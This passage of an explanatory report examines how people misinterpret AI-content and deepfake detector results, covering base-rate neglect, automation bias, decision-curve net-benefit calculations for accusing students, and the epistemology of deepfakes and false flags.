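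These successes show that detectors can expose fakes, but not that they are faster than other methods. Theodosiou's article appeared 11 days after the protests, and Full Fact could have used the football kit to reject its picture. A watermark check takes seconds, though, so a newsroom loses little time by starting with one, if it then asks what the AI tool did. In December 2026 a photograph of the American congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father turned out to carry an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) explains that somebody had digitally altered parts of the real photograph to protect the family's privacy.

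## How do non-experts read a detector's result?

When X users shared Hive's score of 96.9% for Netanyahu's café video, some treated it as proof that the video was fake. Most people who see such a score don't know how the detector works or how often it errs, and they can make five mistakes: taking the score as the probability that someone is guilty, ignoring the base rate, trusting the detector over better evidence, treating an unflagged item as genuine, or stopping their checks once they have a number. Researchers have tested for some of these mistakes in people using detectors, mostly with videos of faces. The main evidence on base rates comes from medical word problems, and some of the evidence on trust in machines comes from a flight simulator.

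### Taking the score as the probability of guilt

*Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), a study based on interviews with educators, describes a student whose work a detector rated "98% AI-generated". She said she had written it in Chinese, translated it with Google Translate, run it through Grammarly and asked a friend to correct it. Staff wanted to remove her from the program. The educator who told the story looked into detectors and learned that people were getting scores of about 100% for a 1994 dissertation.

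As with the translated Vietnamese essay discussed earlier, the flag may have been right about the wording without showing that she broke a rule.

Some detectors display results that few users could read correctly. In 2023, Weber-Wulff and colleagues found tools that reported "perplexity = 137.222" and "Burstiness Score: 17104.959", which mean nothing to users who don't know the usual range for human writing. Another tool, Compilatio, showed "NaN% reliability" beside a picture of a robot's head. NaN stands for "not a number" and indicates a failed calculation. The researchers counted the robot's head as a verdict of AI. Turnitin first displayed its similarity score, which measures overlap with existing sources and was often high for ChatGPT's text. Users had to click on a number that did not look clickable to see the AI result, so an instructor could have mistaken the similarity score for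 the AI score.

Specialists also mix up the different percentages. The same study warns that for GPTZero, "half of the positive classifications would be false accusations", but the 50% is a false-positive rate. The researchers tested 18 human-written documents, half of them machine-translated into English, and GPTZero flagged 9 of the 18. It missed 3 of the 36 AI-generated documents, so about 9 of its 42 flags, or 21%, were false.

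It is hard to find experiments that show teachers an essay checker's report and record what they conclude. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes an imaginary professor who accuses a student after seeing "95% AI" and then can't defend the accusation at a hearing. The interviews in *Don't Forget the Teachers* can't show how common this mistake is either, because only three educators said they used detectors, while ten said they relied on their intuition to recognize AI writing.

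### Ignoring the base rate

In a 1973 study of base-rate neglect, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each one was to describe an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. The average answers were about 55% and 50%, respectively. By Bayes' theorem, if 50% was right for a sketch in the second group, 84% was right for it in the first. People did use the base rate when they had no sketch, so a little specific information was enough to make them neglect it.

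In 1978, Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test for it with a 5% false-positive rate. They asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing else about the person. The answer is about 2%, which 11 of the 60 gave. The most common answer, given by 27, was 95%. An instructor makes the same mistake by assuming that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate is 99% likely to be right about a flagged student.

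Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) found that people solve probability problems more accurately when the numbers are given as counts instead of percentages. In the percentage version of their breast cancer screening problem, 1% of women have the disease, and the test is positive for 80% of women who have it and 9.6% of women who don't. In the count version, 10 of 1,000 women have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. A reader of the count version can see that only 8 of the 103 women with a positive test are ill, because the counts include the base rate. Students reasoned correctly on 16% of the problems with percentages and 46% of those with counts.

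Later studies confirmed the advantage of counts but found lower success rates. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of experiments and found that only about 24% of people solved such problems with counts, compared with about 4% with percentages.

These experiments probably make the task look easier than it is for a teacher, because their problems supply every number. A teacher who sees only a score has to find the false-positive rate and estimate the base rate before calculating anything. It is uncertain whether counts would help as much in a detector's report.

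People can adjust to a base rate that they experience. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, asked people to judge videos without a detector and told them after each one whether they had been right. When half of the videos were deepfakes (videos manipulated by AI), people caught 73% of them. When only a fifth were deepfakes, they caught 55%, mainly because they became less willing to call any video fake. That is a reasonable response to rarer fakes, although it lets a larger share of them through. Teachers rarely find out whether a flag was correct, so they have little chance to learn this way.

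### Trusting the detector over one's own judgment

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed experiment on people using a detector. Visitors to a website watched ten-second clips of unknown actors, knowing that half were deepfakes, and moved a slider to show how confident they were that each clip was real or fake. They then saw a detector's estimate of the probability that the clip was fake and could move the slider again. The detector had won a contest among 2,116 teams.

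Among 304 recruited participants, the detector raised the share of correct judgments from 66% to 73%. The table shows how the effect depended on whether the detector was right. The last two rows cover deepfakes of political leaders, which the researchers left out of the overall figures.

| Videos | What the detector showed | Change in viewers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clips of actors | The correct answer | Up 10.4 points |
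| 10 clips of actors | A wrong or undecided answer | Down 2.7 points |
| Deepfake of Kim Jong-un | 2% likely to be fake | From 56% to 34% |
| Deepfake of Vladimir Putin | 8% likely to be fake | From 70% to 55% |

The 2.7-point loss may understate the harm of detector errors, because the detector was undecided on most of those ten clips. The published percentages imply that it gave a 50–50 answer on seven of them and called a fake real on the other three. It never called a real clip fake, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a false flag, which is the error that matters most to an accused student or a war photographer.

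Confident errors do much more harm. If viewers lost 22 points with each wrong result, as they did with the Kim video, and gained 10.4 with each correct one, the detector would have to be right about 68% of the time to help people on average. It was right on 80% of the clips in the experiment but only 65% of the contest's full set of 4,000 videos.

Some researchers worry that people ignore good advice from detectors. People in the experiment adjusted their answers in 24% of trials and switched between "real" and "fake" in 12%, which Josephs and colleagues consider surprisingly low. They also cite a study by Boyd and colleagues in which people with access to a 90% accurate detector were right only 63% of the time.

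People were less stubborn than the 12% switching rate suggests, because they had no reason to switch when the detector agreed with them. If their errors were independent of the detector's, people and the detector would have disagreed in about 31% of trials, and people would have switched in roughly four of every ten disagreements.

The people who defer to a detector are not necessarily the ones who should. Josephs and colleagues ran a similar test with 298 people and a pretend detector that was always right. People who were more confident in their first answers were less likely to adjust them, but people who were more accurate were no less likely to do so. An instructor who is sure she can recognize AI writing may therefore ignore a correct result, while a less confident colleague accepts a wrong one.

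People also weigh a detector's advice against other sources. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, participants estimated how much of a news article was written by a person rather than by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from other people. They relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers, but in a 2025 round, participants relied more on language experts than on ChatGPT. Their estimates improved mainly when they followed good advice. Another online experiment, *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), found that its 400 participants' dependence on a deepfake detector was related to the risk they perceived.

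People outside a laboratory may be less able to judge for themselves whether something is fake. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) showed deepfakes to people without telling them to look for fakes, and they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Nobody in that study had a detector, so it can't show whether unsuspecting viewers would defer to one more often.

### Treating an unflagged item as genuine

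The Kim and Putin videos show how a clean result can mislead. At least 39% of the people who had correctly judged the Kim video to be fake changed their minds after seeing the detector's 2% score, and at least 21% did so for the Putin video. Groh and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because its makers had trained it on face swaps, while these videos had altered lip movements. Viewers had better evidence than the score, since they could consider whether either leader speaks English, sounds like that or would say such a thing, and most had judged the videos well before they saw the score.

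Research on automation has found a similar effect. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that announced important events. When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. Both groups could see the events on their instruments, but the students with the computer had apparently come to take the lack of an announcement as a sign that nothing was happening. An instructor who reads essays less closely because they expect the detector to catch any AI writing could make the same mistake, though reading an essay is a very different task from monitoring a cockpit.

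Labels on some items can also make people trust the rest. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) call this the implied truth effect. They showed people news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. People who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group saw a "FALSE" stamp on some of the false headlines. They would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines, but 36.2% of the false headlines without a stamp.

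The stamp cut sharing of the headlines that carried it by 13.7 points and raised sharing of unstamped false headlines by 6.4 points. If those effects stayed the same, stamping fewer than about 32% of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. But the effect on unstamped headlines would probably shrink if stamps were rare.

The platforms that Indicator tested labeled about a third of its AI-generated posts, which leaves many AI images unlabeled beside labeled ones. This doesn't show that the platforms have made people more gullible. Pennycook's labels said that a headline was false, while an AI label only describes how an item was made, and there is much less evidence that people are misled by missing AI labels than by missing "false" labels.

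### Doubting real items after a warning

Wrongly flagging a true report as AI-generated can also make some readers doubt it, even though the flag doesn't mean the report is false. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Readers rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label saying "false". Readers assumed that AI had produced the labeled headlines without human supervision, and the effect disappeared when the label was defined as meaning less AI involvement than that.

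General warnings can make people suspect genuine items. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people watched five videos, one of which was a deepfake. Without a warning, they were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real videos. Of those told that at least one video was fake, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one video at random. Nearly half picked more than one video, so they rejected at least one that was real.

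Teaching people to spot fakes can have a similar effect. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022), people who were told which signs to look for identified more of the fake faces but misjudged more of the real ones, apparently because they called more faces fake overall.

Even without advice, the recruits in the experiment by Groh and colleagues grew more suspicious as they went along. By their last video, they were about 18% better at detecting deepfakes and 18% worse at recognizing real videos than at the start, so their overall accuracy did not improve. Anger may also make people more suspicious, and many people who check pictures from a war are already angry. In the same experiment, people who had first done an exercise designed to make them angry were 5.2 points more likely to call a real video fake, although the difference was no longer significant after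 they saw the detector's result.

People can become suspicious of real items and still be influenced by fakes. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* tested a deepfake that made a woman look guilty. Among viewers who got no warning, 49 of 56 (88%) believed she was guilty. Among those warned about that specific video, 28 of 50 (56%) still did. A fake video gives no reason to think her guilty, though it doesn't show that she is innocent. A correct flag may therefore come too late to undo the impression a fake has made.

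### Stopping once a score is in hand

The best evidence on whether people stop investigating once they have a score comes from a role-playing exercise. Researchers at the University of Mississippi and the Rochester Institute of Technology built DeFake, a detector for journalists. To see how reporters would use it under pressure, they wrote breaking-news scenarios in the style of Dungeons & Dragons, in which each choice has consequences.

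In South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*, reporter Scott Morgan describes trying an early version of DeFake. In the first scenario, Elon Musk's real Twitter account announced that he was leaving Tesla. Morgan could call the company, search for context, publish the story as real or fake, or publish nothing. While he hesitated, the retweets piled up and Tesla's shares fell 5%. The tweet turned out to come from a hacker. In two later scenarios, DeFake rated the videos as probably fake, and Morgan already thought the circumstances seemed off.

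In the full study, "Dungeons & Deepfakes", 24 American journalists played through such scenarios. According to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024), they usually tried traditional methods first, such as contacting sources they knew, and turned to the detector when they ran into obstacles such as lack of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large political or social impact. A few relied too much on the detector, especially when its result matched their first impression.

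When a detector's result matches what a reporter already believes, the reporter sees no conflict to resolve and can easily stop checking. A conflicting result at least prompts further checking. The researchers have since run the game with journalists in Bangladesh and observed both automation bias (undue trust in a machine's answer) and confirmation bias (a preference for evidence that fits existing beliefs).

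Twenty-four players are too few to estimate how often journalists over-rely on detectors in newsrooms. They also knew they were testing a deepfake detector, which probably made them more careful than usual. In the game, the journalists did not normally over-rely on the detector, but they did in particular circumstances, which a deadline during a breaking story can create.

Instructors describe using detectors to support suspicions they already have. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), a study of posts on online forums, quotes one who ran a text through two ChatGPT detectors. Both flagged it, and the instructor added that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector". The instructor may well have been right, but someone this certain has little reason to ask the student for drafts. The post also doesn't show whether the instructor would have reconsidered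 if the detectors had not flagged the text.

Skitka and colleagues told students in a flight simulator that all the instruments other than the computer were completely reliable. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students still took it about 65% of the time, although checking those instruments would have revealed the error.

Newsrooms have no tool that is always right, but journalists can call sources and look for earlier copies. Saniat Sohrawardi, one of the game's designers, says journalists should be able to verify anything from its context without a detector, though more slowly. Two of his colleagues on the study have since co-written *Fake-Checking*, a book that teaches journalists to combine detection software with editorial judgment and source checks, according to the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026).

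## When does a detector leave people worse informed?

A detector causes net epistemic harm when people who rely on or hear of its results hold less accurate beliefs than they would without it. Decision theorists have proved that free information cannot, on average, harm an ideal reasoner, so a detector can cause such harm only if some assumption of the proof fails in practice.

### Why free information should help

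The best-known version of the proof comes from the statistician I. J. Good in 1967, although Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, finds it in a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Suppose an instructor is deciding whether to question a student and can first see a detector's result at no cost. She can plan a response to each result, such as questioning the student after a flag and doing nothing otherwise. One plan is to ignore the result and do what she would have done without it. The best plan is at least as good as that one, and better if some result would give her good reason to change her decision.

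In 1997, Graham Oddie proved a similar result about beliefs. According to Pettigrew, it shows that gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of a person's beliefs and often raises it. Both results describe what to expect on average before seeing the evidence, so a detector can still mislead an ideal reasoner about a particular essay.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow list the assumptions behind Good's proof. Looking must take no money or time and must not mean giving up other opportunities. The person must revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then choose the best option. Looking must also not affect the events that decide how well each option turns out. Detectors can break all of these assumptions. A quick score can replace a better check, readers can misjudge scores or see only the results that someone chose to show them, and the people being checked can change their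 behavior.

Ahmed and Salow also argue that the proof holds only if people know what evidence they have received. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 positions, which a person can read only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the person now leans towards "even", which is wrong. The same happens at every position, so someone betting on odd or even should refuse a free glance. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence works this way, but anyone who expects to misread a score can still reasonably choose not to see it, and universities that switch off a detector make that choice for their staff.

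### A worked example

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them by AI. It flags 90 AI essays and 99 human ones. Mean squared error measures how accurate a reader's beliefs are, and lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the reader's probability that AI wrote an essay and the true value, which is 1 for an AI essay and 0 for a human one.

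A reader who ignores the detector gives every essay a 1% chance of being AI-written. The squared error is 0.99² for each of the 100 AI essays and 0.01² for each of the 9,900 human ones, which averages 0.0099 per essay.

A naive reader believes "98%" whenever the detector flags an essay and stays at 1% for the rest:

| Essays | Number | Naive belief | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, flagged | 90 | 98% | 0.04 |
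| Human, flagged | 99 | 98% | 95.08 |
| AI, not flagged | 10 | 1% | 9.80 |
| Human, not flagged | 9,801 | 1% | 0.98 |

The naive reader's total error is 105.9, or 0.0106 per essay, so this reader would have been better off without the detector. Nearly all of the error comes from the 99 honest writers. A reader who interprets the results correctly puts the chance that an essay is AI-written at 48% after a flag and 0.1% otherwise, and has an error of 0.0057 per essay.

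A reader who interprets a detector's result correctly is never worse informed on average. The improvement equals the average squared distance between the reader's new beliefs and the base rate, and an average of squares can't be negative.

The naive reader, who believes a flagged essay is 98% likely to be AI-written, has no such protection. That belief is more accurate than the base rate only if the positive predictive value is closer to 98% than to the base rate. In this example, the base rate is 1% and the positive predictive value is 47.6%, just below the halfway point of 49.5%, so the detector leaves the naive reader slightly worse informed. The two beliefs would be equally accurate at a base rate of about 1.1%. When AI-made items are rare, this break-even base rate is approximately the false-positive rate divided by the sensitivity.

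| Base rate | Ignores the detector | Believes "98%" on every flag | Reads results correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0106 | 0.0057 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.084 | 0.036 |

At a base rate of 30%, 97% of the flags are right, so "98%" is almost correct and even the naive reader is much better informed on average. But that reader still believes that 70 of the 7,000 honest writers are almost certainly cheating.

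The break-even point varies widely between detectors. It is about 5% for Schnell's detector, which has a 5% false-positive rate, and about 0.01% for a detector with the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured for the best tools. ScamAI flagged 80% of the seriously altered war photographs and 40% of the untouched ones, so someone who was 98% sure that each flagged picture was altered would be better informed only if more than about 81% of the pictures were altered.

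At a 1% base rate, the harm is small enough that whether it appears at all depends on how we measure error. The logarithmic score, which penalizes mistakes more heavily the more confident the belief was, is 0.056 for someone who ignores the detector and 0.053 for the naive reader, who therefore does slightly better. If the naive reader believed "99%" instead, they would do worse than someone who ignores the detector on both measures.

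### Harm without misreading a score

People can understand a detector's error rates and still end up worse informed, for example when they see only selected results. Ahmed and Salow cite 1989 work by the economist John Geanakoplos showing that free information can do harm when people take a signal at face value. Viewers can easily make this mistake with a screenshot of a flag if they don't also ask how the person who posted it chose that detector.

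This kind of selection weakens the evidence from image detectors as much as it did for the five text detectors in the earlier example. Based on NewsGuard's few pictures, a flag from AI or Not, if that tool was chosen in advance, would raise a 5% suspicion of serious alteration to 44%. Learning only that at least one of the five image tools flagged the picture would raise the same suspicion to at most 12%.

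A detector can also leave people worse informed by replacing a better check. Suppose 10% of the pictures reaching a newsroom are AI-made. A reporter who traces each picture to its source settles nine out of ten and puts the chance that each of the others is AI-made at 10%, for a mean squared error of 0.009. If she relies instead on the detector from the worked example, her error doubles to 0.018, even if she reads every result correctly. But if tracing is so slow that she can settle only one picture in ten, her error without the detector is 0.081, and switching to the detector cuts it to 0.018.

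Detectors may also change the behavior of people whose work is checked. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, describes focus groups in which the most common reason students gave for avoiding generative AI was fear of a misconduct accusation. Some may have avoided uses that their courses allowed.

Students who use a chatbot may learn to evade the detector. If AI wrote 10% of the essays and two-thirds of those students rewrote theirs enough to escape detection, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 30%. The share of flags that are correct would fall from 91% to 77%, and the share of AI essays among the unflagged ones would rise from 1% to 7%. An instructor who still relied on the old figures would overestimate how reliable both results are.

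An instructor should trust a flag less after the detector has succeeded in discouraging AI use. If fear of the detector cut the share of AI essays from 10% to 2%, only 65% of the flags would then be right.

### Better beliefs, worse decisions

More accurate beliefs can still lead to harmful decisions, because a good decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a false accusation is 19 times as bad as missing a student who cheated. Accusing a student is worthwhile only if the probability that they cheated is above 95%, because at 95% there are 19 guilty students for every innocent one.

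A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. A flag from the detector in the example multiplies the odds by 90, so the odds before the flag must be at least 19 to 90 to reach 95%, a base rate of about 17%. Schnell's detector would need a base rate of 50%, and the best detectors only about 0.2%. These figures assume that the course forbids any AI writing the detector flags.

Medical researchers have a standard way to make this calculation. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

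net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases, and p is the lowest probability at which the decision-maker would act. If p is 95%, each false positive counts 19 times as much as a true positive. The formula also works for milder responses. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure, which makes p 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. If failing to talk to a student who used AI is four times as bad as an unnecessary conversation, p is also 20%, and each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive.

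A detector has to have a higher net benefit than two policies that don't need one, acting on nobody and acting on everybody. Acting on nobody has a net benefit of zero. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* explains this comparison for medical tests. The table shows the net benefit per 100 essays for the detector in the example.

| Base rate | Accuse every flagged student | Talk to every flagged student | Talk to every student |
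|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −17.9 | +0.7 | −23.8 |
| 10% | −8.1 | +8.8 | −12.5 |
| 30% | +13.7 | +26.8 | +12.5 |
| 80% | +68.2 | +72.0 | +75.0 |

At a 10% base rate, the error in the naive reader's beliefs falls from 0.090 to 0.026, yet accusing every flagged student does more harm than good. This pattern holds for every base rate between about 1% and 17%. So evidence that a detector makes instructors better informed on average doesn't show that they should accuse anyone based on its results.

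Talking to flagged students is still worthwhile, though barely, when only 1% of essays are AI-written. When more than about 71% of essays are AI-written, talking to every student is better, because the detector would only lead the instructor to skip some students they should have talked to.

The weights these formulas give to each kind of error are value judgments. An instructor who thinks a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a missed case needs 99% certainty to justify an accusation, which with this detector requires a base rate of about 52%. The formulas treat all false positives alike, although ten false flags on one student may do more damage than one on each of ten students.

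### Do false flags take information away from real recordings?

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that deepfakes harm people who watch genuine recordings by reducing the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. He uses a measure from Brian Skyrms, under which a video carries information that an event happened if such a video is more probable when the event happened than when it did not. The ratio of those probabilities, also called the likelihood ratio, measures how much information the video carries.

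Suppose a politician who takes a bribe has a 20% chance of appearing in a video that shows it, and an honest politician has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a convincing fake. The video multiplies the odds of bribery by 200. If deepfakes become easy to make and the honest politician's chance rises to 2%, the same video multiplies the odds by only 10. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains Fallis's comparison with snakes, in which a venomous coral snake's coloring is a weaker warning where harmless king snakes look similar, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

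This account may also apply to false flags, since they too weaken the effect of genuine recordings. Harris points out that knowledge requires belief, so suspicion that stops someone believing a genuine video deprives them of knowledge. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* makes the related point that if we keep wondering whether authentic videos are fake, our loss of trust weakens the justification that videos give us. A false flag can create this kind of doubt about a real war photograph.

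The main problem with the extension is that Fallis's measure depends on how often real and fake recordings appear, and a detector doesn't create any fakes. By his measure, even an imperfect detector adds information for a viewer who weighs its flags correctly. Suppose it flags half of the fake bribery videos and 13% of the genuine ones. An unflagged video now multiplies the odds of bribery by about 17 instead of 10, because 17.4% of guilty politicians and 1% of honest ones would appear in one. A flagged video multiplies them by 2.6, so it is still evidence that the politician took a bribe. False flags do reduce viewers' trust, but that is the misreading problem again.

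I think this objection is right about flags themselves, but false flags could still reduce information in Fallis's sense, because photographers who expect a detector to discredit their work may publish less of it. If half of the genuine bribery videos never appeared, each video that did would multiply the odds by 5 instead of 10. The photographer Erfan Kouchari took down his unedited pictures from Tehran after an X user posted fake "heatmaps" of his work, but we can't tell from one case how common such withdrawals are or what causes them.

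Two other philosophers, Atencia-Linares and Artiga, accept in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that this seriously threatens videos' value as evidence. They argue that most people who take photographs want accurate ones, that faking takes extra effort, and that professions such as journalism punish it. Faking takes much less effort now than in 2022, so that part of the argument is weaker. They also argue that trusting a signal that is often false can be worthwhile if believing a fake does little harm and rejecting a genuine one does a lot. For example, a bee loses little by visiting a flower without pollen.

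That argument applies to flags too. When ignoring real evidence of an attack would be very harmful, a weak flag is a reason to investigate a picture further, not to dismiss it. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, similarly argues that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognize the role of social norms in how people learn from recordings. On that view, a photographer's reputation and a newsroom's rules protect the value of pictures, and a detector at most supplements them.

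### Three views on using detectors

Ardito, a mathematics lecturer at the University of Manchester, argues that universities should not use detectors in assessment at all. One of his reasons is that nobody can check a flag against a source. Another is that detectors are more likely to flag a student who polishes her own essay with a chatbot than one who generates an essay and changes some words, although only the first student did the learning. He compares chatbots to calculators, which mathematics teachers exclude by setting supervised tests rather than by trying to detect their use afterwards.

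Some of his arguments are out of date. His warning that false flags add up over a degree assumes a 1% error rate. At 0.01%, a student who writes 70 essays has a 0.7% chance of being falsely flagged. He also expected detectors to fall further behind as chatbots improved, but the best ones have not. His other arguments don't depend on error rates, because a perfectly accurate detector would still flag a student who used AI but did the learning.

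However, removing detectors doesn't stop instructors from suspecting students. Essays that the admissions officers suspected had only twice the odds of being classified as AI by GPTZero, and Ardito himself warns that people are overconfident about recognizing AI writing. An instructor who replaces a good detector with a hunch may be less well informed. Ardito's position works best when a university also changes its assessments so that nobody needs to guess who wrote an essay, as the University of New England did.

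A more common view is that a flag should only prompt further inquiry. According to Do, a score can justify "a closer look, never a verdict". Hao opposes bans, writing "We do not ban cars because of car accidents", and wants institutions to agree on rules for detectors instead of leaving the decision to individual instructors. He also suggests combining take-home essays with supervised writing so that instructors can compare the two.

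Schnell supports this view with a mathematical argument like Good's. An instructor who can choose each question based on the last answer could always ask a fixed list of questions. The freedom to adapt therefore can't make the best possible interview less informative, and it can make it much more informative.

The net-benefit table supports this view, since talking to flagged students helped at every base rate. But a conversation may not be conclusive. Suppose 70% of students who used a chatbot and 10% of those who did not struggle to explain their essay. At a 1% base rate, a flagged student who struggles has an 86% probability of having used AI, which is below the 95% needed for an accusation. At a 10% base rate, the probability is 99%. The conversation also has to be a genuine test. Australian Catholic University had already told its staff not to refer cases on a flag alone, but students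 there still had to prove their innocence.

Few people, if any, seem to argue that institutions can rely on a detector for ordinary coursework once its measured error is very low. Jabarian and Imas come closest by proposing a strict cap on false positives. Even Turnitin and GPTZero advise against treating a result as proof of misconduct. Hao is more optimistic about standardized tests than about open settings, because the questions are fixed and testing organizations can measure errors on thousands of genuine answers. Even for those tests, he wants other evidence to support a detector's result.

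A detector's flag can be stronger evidence than critics often admit. With 97% sensitivity and a 0.01% false-positive rate, a flagged essay has a 95% chance of being AI-written even when only 1 essay in 500 is. That depends on the error rate holding for the essays an institution actually checks. If the true rate were 0.6%, which a test with no false positives on 495 human-written texts can't rule out, about 11% of essays would have to be AI-written for a flag to give the same certainty. A college could narrow the uncertainty by testing the detector on a few thousand of its own essays from before ChatGPT, but it would need to allow for changes in how students write. It would still have to find out whether a flagged student broke a rule.

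### Conditions that predict harm or benefit

A detector is likely to do net harm when:

- **AI-made items are rare and people treat a flag as near-certain.** A prime minister's account seldom posts a fabricated video, but X users took Hive's 96.9% for Netanyahu's café video as proof.
- **The detector's error rate comes from different material.** The open Pangram model wrongly flagged older web pages that mixed English with another language far more often than it flagged the human texts in a benchmark.
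- **People see only the flags.** The AI or Not screenshot from October 2023 reached far more people than Hany Farid's analysis is likely to have reached, and four other detectors had rated the photograph real.
- **The score replaces stronger evidence.** Most viewers recognized the Kim Jong-un deepfake from its content until a detector put the chance of a fake at 2%.
- **A penalty follows before anyone gathers new evidence.** Adelphi University found Orion Newby responsible although he had denied using AI and sent in two contrary results.
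- **The label answers a different question from the one people are asking.** Instagram's "Made with AI" label on a picture of the Galata Tower reflected the removal of a speck of dust.

It is likely to do net good when:

- **Chance hits are very rare and other evidence can settle what the AI did.** The watermark in the McConnell hospital picture tied it to an AI tool, and a search for an original could test whether the tool had invented the scene.
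- **AI use is common and the false-positive rate is known for the same kind of text.** At its strictest setting, GPTZero's flags on the 2025 admissions essays were almost all correct if its earlier error rate still held.
- **The result joins a check that makes different mistakes.** When the investigator in the study by Rettinger and colleagues agreed with a classifier, they were right 97% of the time.
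- **The aim is to measure a collection, not to judge one item.** The web-content study could estimate how much AI text is online with a detector that was often wrong about single pages.

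## How should a detector's result be reported?

Some of the harm a detector does comes from how people report its results. An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" will probably draw a different conclusion than one who reads that the detector flags 10 of every 1,000 human-written essays. The table compares six ways to report a result.

| Format | What it tells the reader | Where it misleads | Tests on readers |
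|---|---|---|---|
| Bare percentage | How high the score was | Readers take it for the probability of guilt | Fact-checkers say they struggle to interpret it |
| Yes or no | Which side of the threshold the item fell on | Weak and strong results look the same | Apparently untested against other formats |
| "Inconclusive" band | That the detector can't tell with confidence | Readers may take it as a mild accusation or as a clean result | Apparently untested |
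| Counts | How many human items get flagged, or how many flags are right | They need a base rate to show the chance that a flag is right | Counts beat percentages in medical problems |
| Likelihood ratio | How far the result should change a prior belief | Readers take strong evidence for weak, or the ratio for the odds of guilt | Many experiments, with no clearly best wording |
| Pointed-out evidence | Which passages or regions to check | A convincing reason can support a wrong verdict | So far, mostly tested on AI judges |

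### What a yes, a no or "inconclusive" leaves out

A yes or no leaves out information in the invented detector's 0-to-100 score. At a threshold of 50, the detector flagged 96 of 100 AI texts and 12 of 100 human ones, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 8. Reporting the same results in three score bands is more useful.

| Score | Human texts | AI texts | Effect on the odds that AI wrote the text |
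|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 88 | 4 | Divides them by 22 |
| 50 to 94 | 11 | 26 | Multiplies them by 2.4 |
| 95 or more | 1 | 70 | Multiplies them by 70 |

A detector that reports only "yes" treats a text that scored 55 like one that scored 99, although a 99 is much stronger evidence. Calling the middle band "inconclusive" fixes this, but readers may think the result means nothing. Here, a score in the middle band is still weak evidence. If one essay in ten is AI-written, it raises the probability that an essay is AI-written from 10% to 21%.

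The inconclusive band can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. Without the band, the detector is right about 184 of 200 texts, or 92%. With it, 37 texts get no verdict, and if the maker leaves them out, the detector is right about 158 of the remaining 163, or 97%. Anyone who publishes an accuracy figure should also report the share of texts that got no verdict.

### Turnitin's floor at 20%

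Turnitin has had its own version of an inconclusive band since July 2024. According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection model*, reports used to show scores below 20% with an asterisk as a warning. They now show the asterisk without the number and highlight no sentences, because false positives are more common in this range. Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that the aim was "to minimise unfounded accusations" and that the detector would miss some AI text as a result.

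Withholding low scores leaves instructors with less information. A chatbot could have written more than 500 words of a 3,000-word essay without the report showing a number or marking a sentence. Because the asterisk differs from a score of 0%, an instructor knows that the detector found something, but neither the instructor nor a student who wants to dispute the result has a passage to examine.

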